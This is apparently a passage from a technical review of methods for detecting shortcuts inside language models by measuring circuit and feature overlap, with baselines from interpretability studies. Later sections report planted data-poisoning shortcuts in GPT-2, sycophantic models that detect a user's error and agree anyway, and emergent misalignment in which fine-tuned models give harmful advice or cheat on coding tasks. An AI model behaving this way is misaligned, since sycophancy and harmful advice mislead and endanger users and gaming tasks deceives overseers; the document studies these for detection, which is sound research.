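A histogram of the pairs would show a separate peak at 0.70 that is not visible in the average. Lowering *P* to 30 would also add the five shortcut features to the list of recurring units. Neither method directly shows which questions use the shortcut, but clustering can.

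### Clustering the questions

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Each prompt described one person giving something to another, and the model had to name the recipient. The 3,000 prompts used 15 wordings, and half of the prompts named the recipient first and the other half the giver. The researchers kept only the prompts that each model answered correctly.

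The distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard index. *Average-linkage clustering* then started with every circuit in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. Averaging over all the prompts would have hidden these differences.

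Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. In GPT-2, the representative circuits of both groups used the same attention head to name the recipient, but the head received different information. It relied on a signal for the second item in a pair when the recipient came second, and on more general cues about sentence structure when the recipient came first. Comparing only the lists of heads would count this as overlap even though the mechanisms differ. The clusters became clearer when the researchers described circuits by their edges, and clearer still when they included the channel that carried the information along each edge.

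The study shows that clustering can separate different mechanisms, but because all its prompts set the same task, it doesn't show that clustering can find one mechanism behind unrelated questions. The overlap test also depends on the choice of distance. In the example where model B uses the shortcut on a third of its questions, the Jaccard distance is 0.86 between two questions it answers with the shortcut and 0.89 for other pairs, a difference barely large enough to separate them. With weighted overlap, the distances are 0.30 and 0.90.

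The tester then needs to find out what the questions in each cluster have in common. Han and colleagues clustered 46 tasks by the neurons they shared and compared the clusters with four kinds of thinking, such as language and social reasoning. The match scored 0.78 on the *adjusted Rand index*, where 1 is a perfect match and a random one scores about 0. A tester could likewise compare the clusters with groupings by subject, format and answer. A cluster with only one subject may reflect ordinary knowledge or a local shortcut, and one with only one format probably reflects format features. The best candidate for a shared shortcut is a cluster that mixes subjects, formats and answers.

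In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) clustered a model's answers to the same question by both meaning and mechanism. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They represented each answer by its meaning and by how much each transcoder feature contributed to it, then looked for a small number of clusters whose members were similar in both respects. A setting controls the relative weight of meaning and mechanism.

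For a question about who sang a certain song, the coarsest clusters grouped answers by style. One contained formatted answers naming a solo artist, another longer descriptions of bands, and a third plain answers. The artists named within a cluster varied widely, so answers with different content had similar attributions.

To check the clusters, Cho and colleagues turned each cluster's most important features up or down and measured whether the model came to favour that cluster's answers. The strength of the change correlated modestly with its effect (0.20 to 0.39), but for clusters based on meaning alone the correlation was close to zero. Similar meaning is therefore a poor guide to whether answers come from the same mechanism.

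Giving weight to meaning is a drawback for the overlap test. A shortcut used for both chemistry and history would produce answers with different meanings, so the clustering might split it in two. It is better to cluster by attribution alone and compare the clusters with the subjects afterwards. Cho and colleagues also subtracted the average attribution across all clusters before comparing them. The overlap test should omit this step, because it would remove a shortcut that every cluster used.

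### Uncertainty when pairs share questions

Two hundred questions give 19,900 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each question appears in 199 of them. One question with unusually common features can raise the overlap in all 199.

Treating the pairs as independent can make the average overlap look far more certain than it is. Suppose the overlap has a standard deviation of 0.1 across 19,900 pairs. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 ÷ √19,900, or about 0.0007. But if half of the variance comes from some questions having generally higher overlap than others, the true standard error is about 0.007, ten times as large.

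The simplest solution is to resample questions instead of pairs, a method called bootstrapping. The tester draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average overlap. They leave out pairs that match a question with itself, since that overlap is always 1. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the averages gives an interval. Both models answered the same questions, so the tester should use the same draws for both and report an interval for the difference in average overlap. If many questions came from the same template, the tester should resample whole templates.

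Permutation tests should also keep each question's overlaps together. When Han and colleagues tested whether tasks that need the same kind of thinking share more neurons, they shuffled the task labels 10,000 times and left the table of overlaps unchanged. Shuffling individual pairs of tasks would have broken the links between the pairs and made the result look more certain.

Tests that shuffle labels need enough labels to produce a small p-value. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) tests whether a model uses more of the same neurons for matching concepts in speech and text than for different concepts. Five emotions can be ordered 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. Two genders can be ordered only two ways, so the smallest is 1/2 and the test can't give a significant result. The study also runs a hypergeometric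 test for each concept. The tests within a task aren't independent because they use the same recorded activity, so the study reports only the largest p-value for each task instead of combining them.

Resampling questions shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but not on the training run. With one suspect model and one reference model, even a very narrow interval can't rule out that another reference model would have as much overlap as the suspect. Training several sibling models without the shortcut gives a direct comparison. If the suspect model were no different from five such siblings, it would still have the highest overlap one time in six. Reducing that to one in twenty would take 19 siblings, so with only a few it is better to report every model's overlap than to calculate a p-value.

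## How much ordinary models share between unrelated tasks

A tester with only a few reference models can use studies of ordinary models to estimate roughly how much overlap is normal. This depends mostly on the size of the unit being compared. Whole attention heads and MLP blocks appear in the circuits for almost any task, while most neurons and features do not.

### Six tasks and five models

Michael Li and Nishant Subramani provide the most direct evidence in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They traced six tasks in five models: the basic and instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Qwen3-4B. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", naming the person who receives an object, picking the colour of an object described in a short passage, and answering science exam questions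 from an easy set and a hard set. The colour and science questions had lettered options.

For each task, the researchers took 1,000 examples and used both EAP-IG and RelP to list the top 10% of units for each example. A task's circuit was the set of units on at least half of its lists. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with neurons. They then set each circuit's units to zero and measured the models' accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

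If a circuit is specific to one task, losing it should harm that task more than losing another task's circuit would. Li and Subramani measure this with the *specificity gap*:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average drop without each of the other tasks' circuits

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing a circuit traced for another task, such as logic or science, lowers it by 55 points on average. The gap is 5 points, so the addition circuit matters little more to addition than the other circuits do. If removing one of the others lowered accuracy by only 20 points on average, the gap would be 40 points.

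The table shows the average gap and the median Reuse@50. Reuse@50 here is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units and method | Reuse@50 within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

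Attention heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's examples, but removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy about as much as removing the task's own. The 5.4-point difference for RelP is an average of about 13 points in the two Gemma models and roughly zero in the other three. Few neurons recur across a task's examples, but removing those few usually harms the task far more than removing another task's neurons does.

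The pattern held when the researchers fixed each unit at its average activity instead of at zero. The gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points for heads and blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

### Why any task's circuit seems to matter

The gap for heads and blocks is small because the circuits are largely the same. With EAP-IG, pairs of circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the index ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for logic and for naming the recipient were identical.

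Changing the attribution method reduced overlap more than changing the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for a single task had an overlap index of 0.23, less than half the index for two different tasks traced with EAP-IG. An overlap of 0.4 could be low for one method and high for another, so a tester can't take a normal level from a study that used a different method.

Li and Subramani also compared the effects of removing different parts of a circuit. They split each pair of circuits into a *shared core* (the heads and blocks in both circuits) and the units found in only one. They used a stricter definition of a circuit here, keeping only units that appeared on all of a task's lists. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the units found in only one task's circuit usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was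 again the exception. When its own units were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

A tester might find that unrelated questions share most of their attention heads and blocks, and that switching these off changes all the answers. These results wouldn't confirm that the model uses a shared shortcut, because much the same would happen in ordinary models.

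### Why smaller units suit the test better

Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped little. The Jaccard index was at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition shared an average of 51 neurons with another task's circuit, while 865 were only in the addition circuit and 2,277 only in the other. This overlap is under 2%, but two random circuits of those sizes would share only about nine neurons.

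The researchers repeated the work with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and got similar results. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, compared with −0.2% for heads and blocks. Features recurred within a task somewhat more than neurons did (average Reuse@50 was 17.3% against 9.4%). The feature circuits were also about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features against 2,242 neurons. The researchers also tried a dictionary four times as large on the three tasks where features recurred most, but recurrence did not increase.

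High overlap in the heads and MLP blocks that two tasks use is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. A shortcut would also be hard to detect at this level, because it can't raise the overlap between circuits that are already identical. Unrelated tasks normally share almost no neurons or features, so a shortcut that added a few strong ones to every task's list could be visible.

But few neurons recur even within a task. When Gemma-2-2B added two-digit numbers, recurring neurons made up only 4% of the average list, compared with 41% for features, even though all of these sums need the same operation. A shortcut might likewise use different neurons on different questions, and a test based on neurons would miss it. Using features only partly solves this problem, since their Reuse@50 was only 2% to 5% on the logic and science questions.

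Units that recur may also have little effect on the answer. When Gemma-2-2B had to name the person who received an object, 256 features appeared on at least half of the lists. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. When the researchers instead removed the top 10% of features for each sentence, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They concluded that the recurring features represented the sentence template, while the features that identified the right person varied between sentences.

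These figures are only a rough guide for a test on a much larger model. The five models have at most 4 billion parameters, and none of the tasks required a long answer or several written steps. Li and Subramani also compared circuits for whole tasks, whereas the overlap test compares lists of units for individual questions, which include many units that a task circuit leaves out.

Reuse also changes during training. In the small open model OLMo-2-1B, reuse of the same heads and blocks within a task was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, and most of the later decline happened between 76 billion and 399 billion. An early checkpoint could therefore have an unusually high baseline level of reuse, which is another reason to use a later one as the reference.

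### Truthfulness and reasoning

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues found little sharing of features in Gemma-2-2B, even between two closely related concepts. They built attribution graphs that explain a probe's score instead of the next word. One probe separated true statements from false ones, and another separated questions that need several steps of reasoning from questions that need only one fact. Of their four concepts, the researchers chose these two as the most likely to share features.

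The reasoning graphs and truthfulness graphs had an average Jaccard index below 0.07 at every combination of layers. They shared fewer than about 40 features per prompt, while in the final layers about 460 features appeared only in the reasoning graphs and about 250 only in the truthfulness graphs. Most of the sharing was between layers at a similar depth. The researchers suggest that the features shared in early layers handle syntax or other general properties of text.

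This result fits the low overlap that Li and Subramani found for features, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Graphs for different prompts about the same concept also overlapped little, so little overlap could be expected between graphs for different concepts. The features that produce a probe's score also often differ from those that produce the model's answer. When Palit and colleagues removed features that appeared only in the graph for the next word, the model changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases, while the probe's score hardly moved. The overlap between the features used for different answers could therefore be quite different from the overlap found for probe scores.

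In the same study, one feature in the first layer appeared in the graphs for 87 of 100 film reviews. It was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so the researchers concluded that it detected the style of a film review rather than the reviewer's opinion. The feature was also one of the most important for detecting toxic text, where they described it as responding to expletives and slurs. An overlap measure would count it as shared between the two tasks, even though it may serve a different function in each.

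### What the shared part consists of

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for Li and Subramani's six tasks each contained roughly 60 heads and blocks, and 17 of these were in all six circuits. Fourteen of the 17 were MLP blocks, which is half of the MLP blocks in the model. The researchers didn't analyse what these do, but suggest they perform general jobs such as storing knowledge. A block in this model contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can easily depend on the same block without depending on the same neurons.

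The other three were attention heads. One was an *attention sink*, a head that sends most of its attention to the start of the text regardless of content. It put 76% of its attention on the marker that opens the text and 10% on the body of the prompt. The second put 74% on the body and focused on the words relevant to the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names when the model had to choose a person. The third split its attention between the opening marker and the body, and on multiple-choice questions it attended to the option letters more than about 90% of heads did.

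None of these heads looks like a shortcut, but a head can recur across tasks and still be one. For example, a head that always picked the second option would also attend to the option letters on every multiple-choice question.

Some features are the equivalent of shared heads, because they are active on a large share of all text. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, call a feature *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that dense features were a fault of the autoencoder's training method. To check, Sun and colleagues removed these features' directions from Gemma-2-2B's recorded activity and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. It learned almost no dense features, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the model itself.

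The researchers identified several kinds, which tend to appear at different depths.

| Kind of dense feature | What it tracks | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph position in early layers, text position throughout |
| Meaningful words | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
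| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about the next word | Near the output |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next word | Final layer |

Dense features can raise the overlap between any two questions. If activity were independent from token to token, a feature active on 10% of tokens would be active at least once in 88% of 20-token questions (1 − 0.9²⁰). Activity often comes in runs, so the real figure would be lower, but dense features will still be active on many unrelated questions. Whether they reach the list depends on how much they contribute to the answer.

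Scoring the difference between a right and a wrong answer removes some shared features, but not alphabet features, which promote words beginning with a particular letter. A feature for "A" helps "Austin" against "Sacramento", and it would also help "Athens" or "Argon" on other questions. Alphabet features made up about 20% of the dense features in the last layer. A tester should therefore use answers with many different first letters, as well as many different words.

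Context-binding features are a more serious problem for the argument behind the test. A pair of them seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Increasing the activity of one feature in a pair tended to move the model's continuation towards the topic that the feature had tracked in that text. An AI judge could usually match the continuation to one of the two topics when given examples from the same text, but when given examples from other texts, it could not do so in 53% to 80% of cases. If a feature of this kind appears in both a chemistry question and a history question, it may track chemistry in one and history in the other, in which case the questions would share a feature without using the same information.

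Dense features can also make the overlap look too low. They often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so one is active when a quantity is high and the other when it is low. Two questions could then depend on the same quantity but have different features on their lists. A tester can avoid this by counting each pair as one unit.

It is best to report the overlap both with and without dense features and to compare each figure with the reference model's. Deleting dense features from every list before measuring the overlap could hide a shortcut that works through one of them. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and some may be noisy mixtures of several rarer features.

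Some common features can change every answer without being related to a shortcut. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) changed the language of a model's output by altering a small set of frequently active features in its final layers. Answers to English questions could all depend on such features, which determine the language of an answer rather than its content.

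### Reuse as a sign of a general method

The test has to allow for sharing, but sharing can also be a good sign, because a model that learns one method and applies it to new problems will use the same units for all of them. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) argued for this interpretation using two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Robert gave a ring to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. In the other, it read a list of coloured objects and had to give the colour of one of them.

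Both tasks require the model to copy the right word from several candidates, although they look different. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most to either task, 25 (78%) mattered to both. In both tasks, some heads detected a repeated word and others used this to decide what to copy. The model used the repetition to identify which name to avoid in the naming task and which object the question was about in the colour task.

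Li and Subramani object that such overlap doesn't establish a shared method, because their circuits for addition and science questions also overlapped heavily. That is a fair criticism of the 78% figure on its own. But Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads, while most of the core shared by all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B consists of MLP blocks. Merullo and colleagues also noted that, in a smaller GPT-2, the circuit for comparing the size of two numbers shared almost no heads with the circuit for the naming task.

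GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, partly because some attention heads that were useful in the naming task were not helping with these questions. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they did in the naming task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the naming circuit. This is their best evidence that the model uses the same method for both tasks, and it is much stronger than a count of shared heads.

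Translation is a clearer case of useful sharing, because a question means the same thing in every language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then replaced the features for finding opposites with features for finding synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, although the researchers had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activity.

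Even for these three prompts, the lists of influential features differed considerably. Of 27 features that the researchers had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three attribution graphs after the researchers removed the graphs' less influential parts. Overlap can therefore be much higher when measured by activity than by attribution.

Lindsey and colleagues also measured how many active features a paragraph shared with its translation, and compared this overlap with that between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs, especially in the middle layers, and the overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language.

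The length of the text affects this measure. A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that translations shared a larger proportion of their features as the samples got longer. To check whether features for position in the text could explain the increase, the researchers compared the first and last sentences of paragraphs. Translated sentences overlapped more at the end, while unrelated sentences overlapped more at the beginning. The researchers took this as evidence that the model represents a text's meaning more fully as it processes more of it. This suggests that very short questions could overlap more in the overlap test simply because the model has little context, so the unrelated questions should have similar lengths.

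More capable models may also share more between tasks. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the ratio of neurons that mattered in every language to neurons that mattered in only some, using 20 open models and six languages. Within a series of similar-sized models, this ratio rose with scores on translated knowledge and mathematics tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. Some series contained only three models, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the figure suggests. It is still a reason to choose a reference model of similar ability, since a stronger model could share more because it generalises better.

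An earlier study, *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024), also found that shared neurons were important to the answers. Disabling the neurons active in all ten languages tested lowered performance by as much as 91.6%. But almost no neuron was shared to the same extent on every example of a task. A neuron might be active in all ten languages for one question and in only a few for the next.

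Translations of a question are related by design, so this work doesn't imply that a good model should have high overlap on questions with different facts and operations. But questions that seem unrelated can share an operation. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation needed the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which the model could get by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. Replacing the feature with one for adding 9 and 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998.

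A question about a journal and a sum like 36 + 59 would look unrelated to most people, so a tester could easily mistake a feature that appeared in both for a shortcut. The tester should first check whether the questions share a calculation or another operation that a careful person would also use.

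## What overlap looks like when the shortcut is known

Ordinary models show roughly how much overlap to expect without a shortcut. To see what a shortcut adds, a tester needs models whose method of answering is already known. Researchers have traced several such models, but none ran the overlap test, so judging whether it would have worked requires some inference. No published study appears to have compared overlap across unrelated questions between a model with a shortcut and a matched model without one.

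### A copyright tag in pictures of horses

The idea of exposing a shortcut by comparing many explanations is older than today's language models. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a method called Spectral Relevance Analysis. It makes a heatmap for each picture, showing which pixels contributed to a classifier's answer, and then groups pictures with similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect a few groups. The best-known discovery was a classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reacting to his questioner's body language.)

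This is much like clustering questions by their attributions, but the heatmaps were easier to compare because the tag was always in roughly the same place. A chemistry question and a history question have no such common position, so the overlap test has to compare internal features instead of words. The classifier also had the same task for every horse picture, so similar heatmaps were not suspicious in themselves. Someone had to look at the group to see that the important pixels showed a tag and not a horse.

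*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by their importance to the model under test, and again by their importance to a second model trained to recognise a sensitive attribute. If the two rankings agree, the first model is probably using the attribute. A tester could do something similar with features, by training a second model to use the suspected shortcut and comparing which features matter to each model, but only after someone has suggested what the shortcut might be.

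### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in GPT-2 and then traced it. They trained the model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and inserted one actor's name only into positive reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, but they changed the model's answers substantially. The table shows its accuracy on new reviews.

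| Review | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

To find the mechanism, the researchers replaced the planted name with a random one and measured how each part of the model affected the answer. A few attention heads near the end of the network had most of the direct effect. These heads attended to the actor's name and passed a label to the position where the model answers, regardless of the rest of the review. The MLP blocks had almost no direct effect, but the heads used information about the name from the first one.

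When the researchers copied this circuit's activity into reviews with random names, it reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. The rest of the effect came through routes they had not identified.

An overlap test would probably have put the main head on most lists if every review contained a planted name and the contrasting prompt had a random name instead. The test would almost certainly have failed on reviews drawn at random from the training data. Only 0.3% of those reviews contain a planted name, so fewer than one pair in 100,000 would have one in both reviews, and the average overlap would hardly change.

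The amount of overlap would also depend on whether it was measured in features or heads. Each label was paired with only one name, so the features for that name would recur along with the heads. If the researchers had used a hundred names, the name features would have varied from review to review and only the heads would have recurred.

High overlap would also be hard to interpret, because the model does the same task on every review and chooses between the same two labels. A model without the shortcut might well use the same few late heads to produce the label each time. Eshuijs and colleagues found that switching off the heads they had identified removed most of the names' effect but hardly changed accuracy on the original reviews, so these heads did more for the shortcut than for ordinary classification, which overlap alone would not have shown.

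### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

The most thorough measurement of overlap between behaviours concerns *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studies twelve open models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, to find out whether a sycophantic model fails to detect the error or detects it and agrees anyway.

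In one set of prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In another, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its output changed between the right and wrong versions, then took the heads with the largest changes on each task. The two tasks used different facts. A head had to meet four criteria to count as part of a shared circuit:

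1. It ranks near the top for both tasks.
2. Its output changes in a similar direction on both.
3. Patching its activity, alone or with the other shared heads, affects the answer.
4. It matters to the model's behaviour, which Pandey assessed separately because the largest models gave mixed results.

Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for the two tasks, with a median of 67%. This overlap was far more than the hypergeometric distribution would predict by chance. It was also significant under a layer-matched permutation test in all eight models that Pandey tested this way. The controls for Gemma-2-2B are more informative than these tests against chance.

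| Task compared with sycophancy | Heads shared, out of the top 15 |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a statement is true | 13 |
| Factual questions that involve judging correctness | 13 |
| Factual questions without that judgement | 5 |
| Expected by chance | About 1 |

Tasks that involved correctness shared 12 to 25 times as many attention heads as chance would predict, while unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic shared four to seven times as many. A shared mechanism can therefore stand out from ordinary sharing even among attention heads, where Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks were almost interchangeable. Pandey's method probably helped, because comparing right and wrong versions of one prompt cancels out much of the general-purpose processing, and because the lists of heads were short.

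The overlap was less striking for features. Across four models, sycophancy and lying shared 21 to 41 of their top 100 sparse autoencoder features, a Jaccard index of 0.12 to 0.26. This is well above chance but lower than the overlap Li and Subramani found between the neurons for easy and hard science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy shared significantly more features with lying than with sentiment, so comparison with a control task was again more useful than the raw figure.

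The overlap also depends on how one scores the heads. Pandey's quick measure records how strongly a head responds to an error, not how much it contributes to the answer. When Pandey patched heads individually, Gemma-2-2B still shared 10 of its top 15, but Llama-3.1-8B shared only 3 of 15, compared with 21 of 32 by the quick measure.

The most worrying result for a tester comes from two versions of one model. When Meta changed the post-training of Llama-3.1-70B to make Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. If a tester had used the newer model as the reference, the overlap in the older one would have looked nearly normal, even though the older model was much more sycophantic.

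Zeroing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and barely changed accuracy on true-or-false statements, so the heads had apparently been reducing sycophancy. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the equivalent heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. A likely reason is that the heads represent the error in both models, but the models use that information differently. Inferring from the overlap alone that these heads cause sycophancy would therefore be wrong for Gemma.

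The same heads can also be important in two tasks without carrying the same information. Some of these heads were also important when the models agreed with opinions on questions that have no factual answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the direction of their output was almost unrelated to its direction when the models agreed with factual errors.

In the largest models, the shared heads were sufficient to affect the answer but not uniquely necessary. Pandey copied their activity from prompts with a correct belief into prompts with a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-70B, this restored 13% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, compared with less than 1% for random heads. Fixing the shared heads at their average activity did not have the expected effect, although it did in Mistral-7B. Pandey attributes this to other pathways in large models that can produce the same effect.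 If so, a model could use the same shortcut through different, interchangeable heads on different questions, and fewer heads would appear on every list.

### A persona behind many kinds of bad advice

There is good evidence that a single feature can affect answers to unrelated prompts, although it comes from models that give harmful answers instead of right ones. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by training copies of the model on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They trained other copies on correct answers. A copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

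The researchers gave the models 44 prompts on a range of topics and recorded their activity with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much the extra training had raised their average activity. They then increased or decreased the activity of the top 1,000 to see which changed the models' behaviour, and selected the ten with the strongest effects. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, whatever subject they had trained on, even when measured on a single prompt.

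The copies trained on correct answers are the kind of reference model the overlap test needs, and the prompts ranged from hangovers to politics. But the researchers measured how active features were, not how much they contributed to each answer, and did not measure overlap between prompts. An overlap test might have found the persona feature by listing the features that recurred in the misaligned models but not in the others. The average Jaccard index would have been less useful, because ten extra features on each list would hardly change it.

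The overlap test also needs questions that the model answers correctly. It might still work for a persona, because the persona's feature sometimes became more active before the models' behaviour changed. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature was noticeably more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same evaluation. Both results came from open-ended prompts, so it is unknown whether the feature would contribute to correct answers about chemistry or history.

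Sarcasm features tended to be more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, while an understatement feature was more active in models trained on subtly wrong advice. A list of suspicious features from one model is therefore only a starting point for examining another.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models. The training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, but weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. A test for recurring features alone would miss the weakened ones, so a tester can also look for features that recur in the reference model and are missing from the suspect one.

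### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A model can also rely on simple rules without using any one rule often enough to produce high overlap. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, answer problems such as 226 − 68. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely as an answer. Others respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Each neuron makes the right answer slightly more likely, and together they usually produce it. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

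About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to answer most problems, and 91% of them matched a pattern that the researchers could describe. To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons the model would need to solve it. Switching off the predicted neurons reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

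Around 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for any of the other three. Two arithmetic problems will therefore share some neurons, but Li and Subramani's results for addition suggest that an arithmetic problem and a history question may share very few. A tester who took low overlap as proof that a model calculates each answer properly would pass a model that relies on a bag of heuristics.

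It is less clear whether these heuristics are shortcuts. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must receive some information about the result, so other parts of the model have already done part of the calculation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) proposes that the heuristics belong to larger circuits that handle units, tens and hundreds separately. Its evidence is a small, preliminary look at neurons in Llama 3 8B, many of which had similar patterns for individual digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) acknowledges that a model may use heuristics and exact calculation together.

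Some of the neurons work in more than one format. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models arithmetic problems as symbols, short stories and Python code. For each format, they selected 2,000 neurons per layer with attribution patching, then re-ranked them with activation patching. The most important neurons were often common to all three formats. Overlap was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as they included lower-ranked neurons, which tended to be specific to one format.

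When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failures for addition and subtraction. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one mechanism, which is not always in the right state. But the copied activity also includes neurons that directly favour the right number, so the high percentage is weaker evidence for a common method than it appears. The more useful finding for the overlap test is that a local method can have high overlap across arithmetic problems in several formats, which is a reason to include related questions as a check.

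### Memorised answers

In trained models, memorisation can produce a more complicated pattern than low overlap, even though a model could store each answer separately. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers, which the models could learn only by memorising.

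The models first learned to give the correct answers even for the examples labelled with wrong ones, and only later memorised the wrong answers. After that, they still computed the correct answer internally. When the researchers read out the second layer of the addition model as if it were the last, they got the first digit of the correct sum for about half of these examples. By the next layer, the first digit of the memorised answer had replaced it almost every time.

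The circuits for memorised and calculated answers overlapped heavily. For the questions about people, the circuit for calculated answers appeared to be contained in the one for memorised answers. The memorised answers also depended on the intermediate step. When the researchers removed the information about who Adam's mentor was, the model became less likely to give the memorised answer, even though it could in principle have stored that answer without knowing the mentor.

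So the very low overlap that Lžičař calculated for an idealised memorising model is not a safe prediction for real ones. However, the circuits in this study are made of heads and MLP blocks in very small models, where heavy overlap is easy to get. The memorised answers were also wrong answers to tasks with a general rule, and a model that memorised isolated facts would have no such rule to build on.

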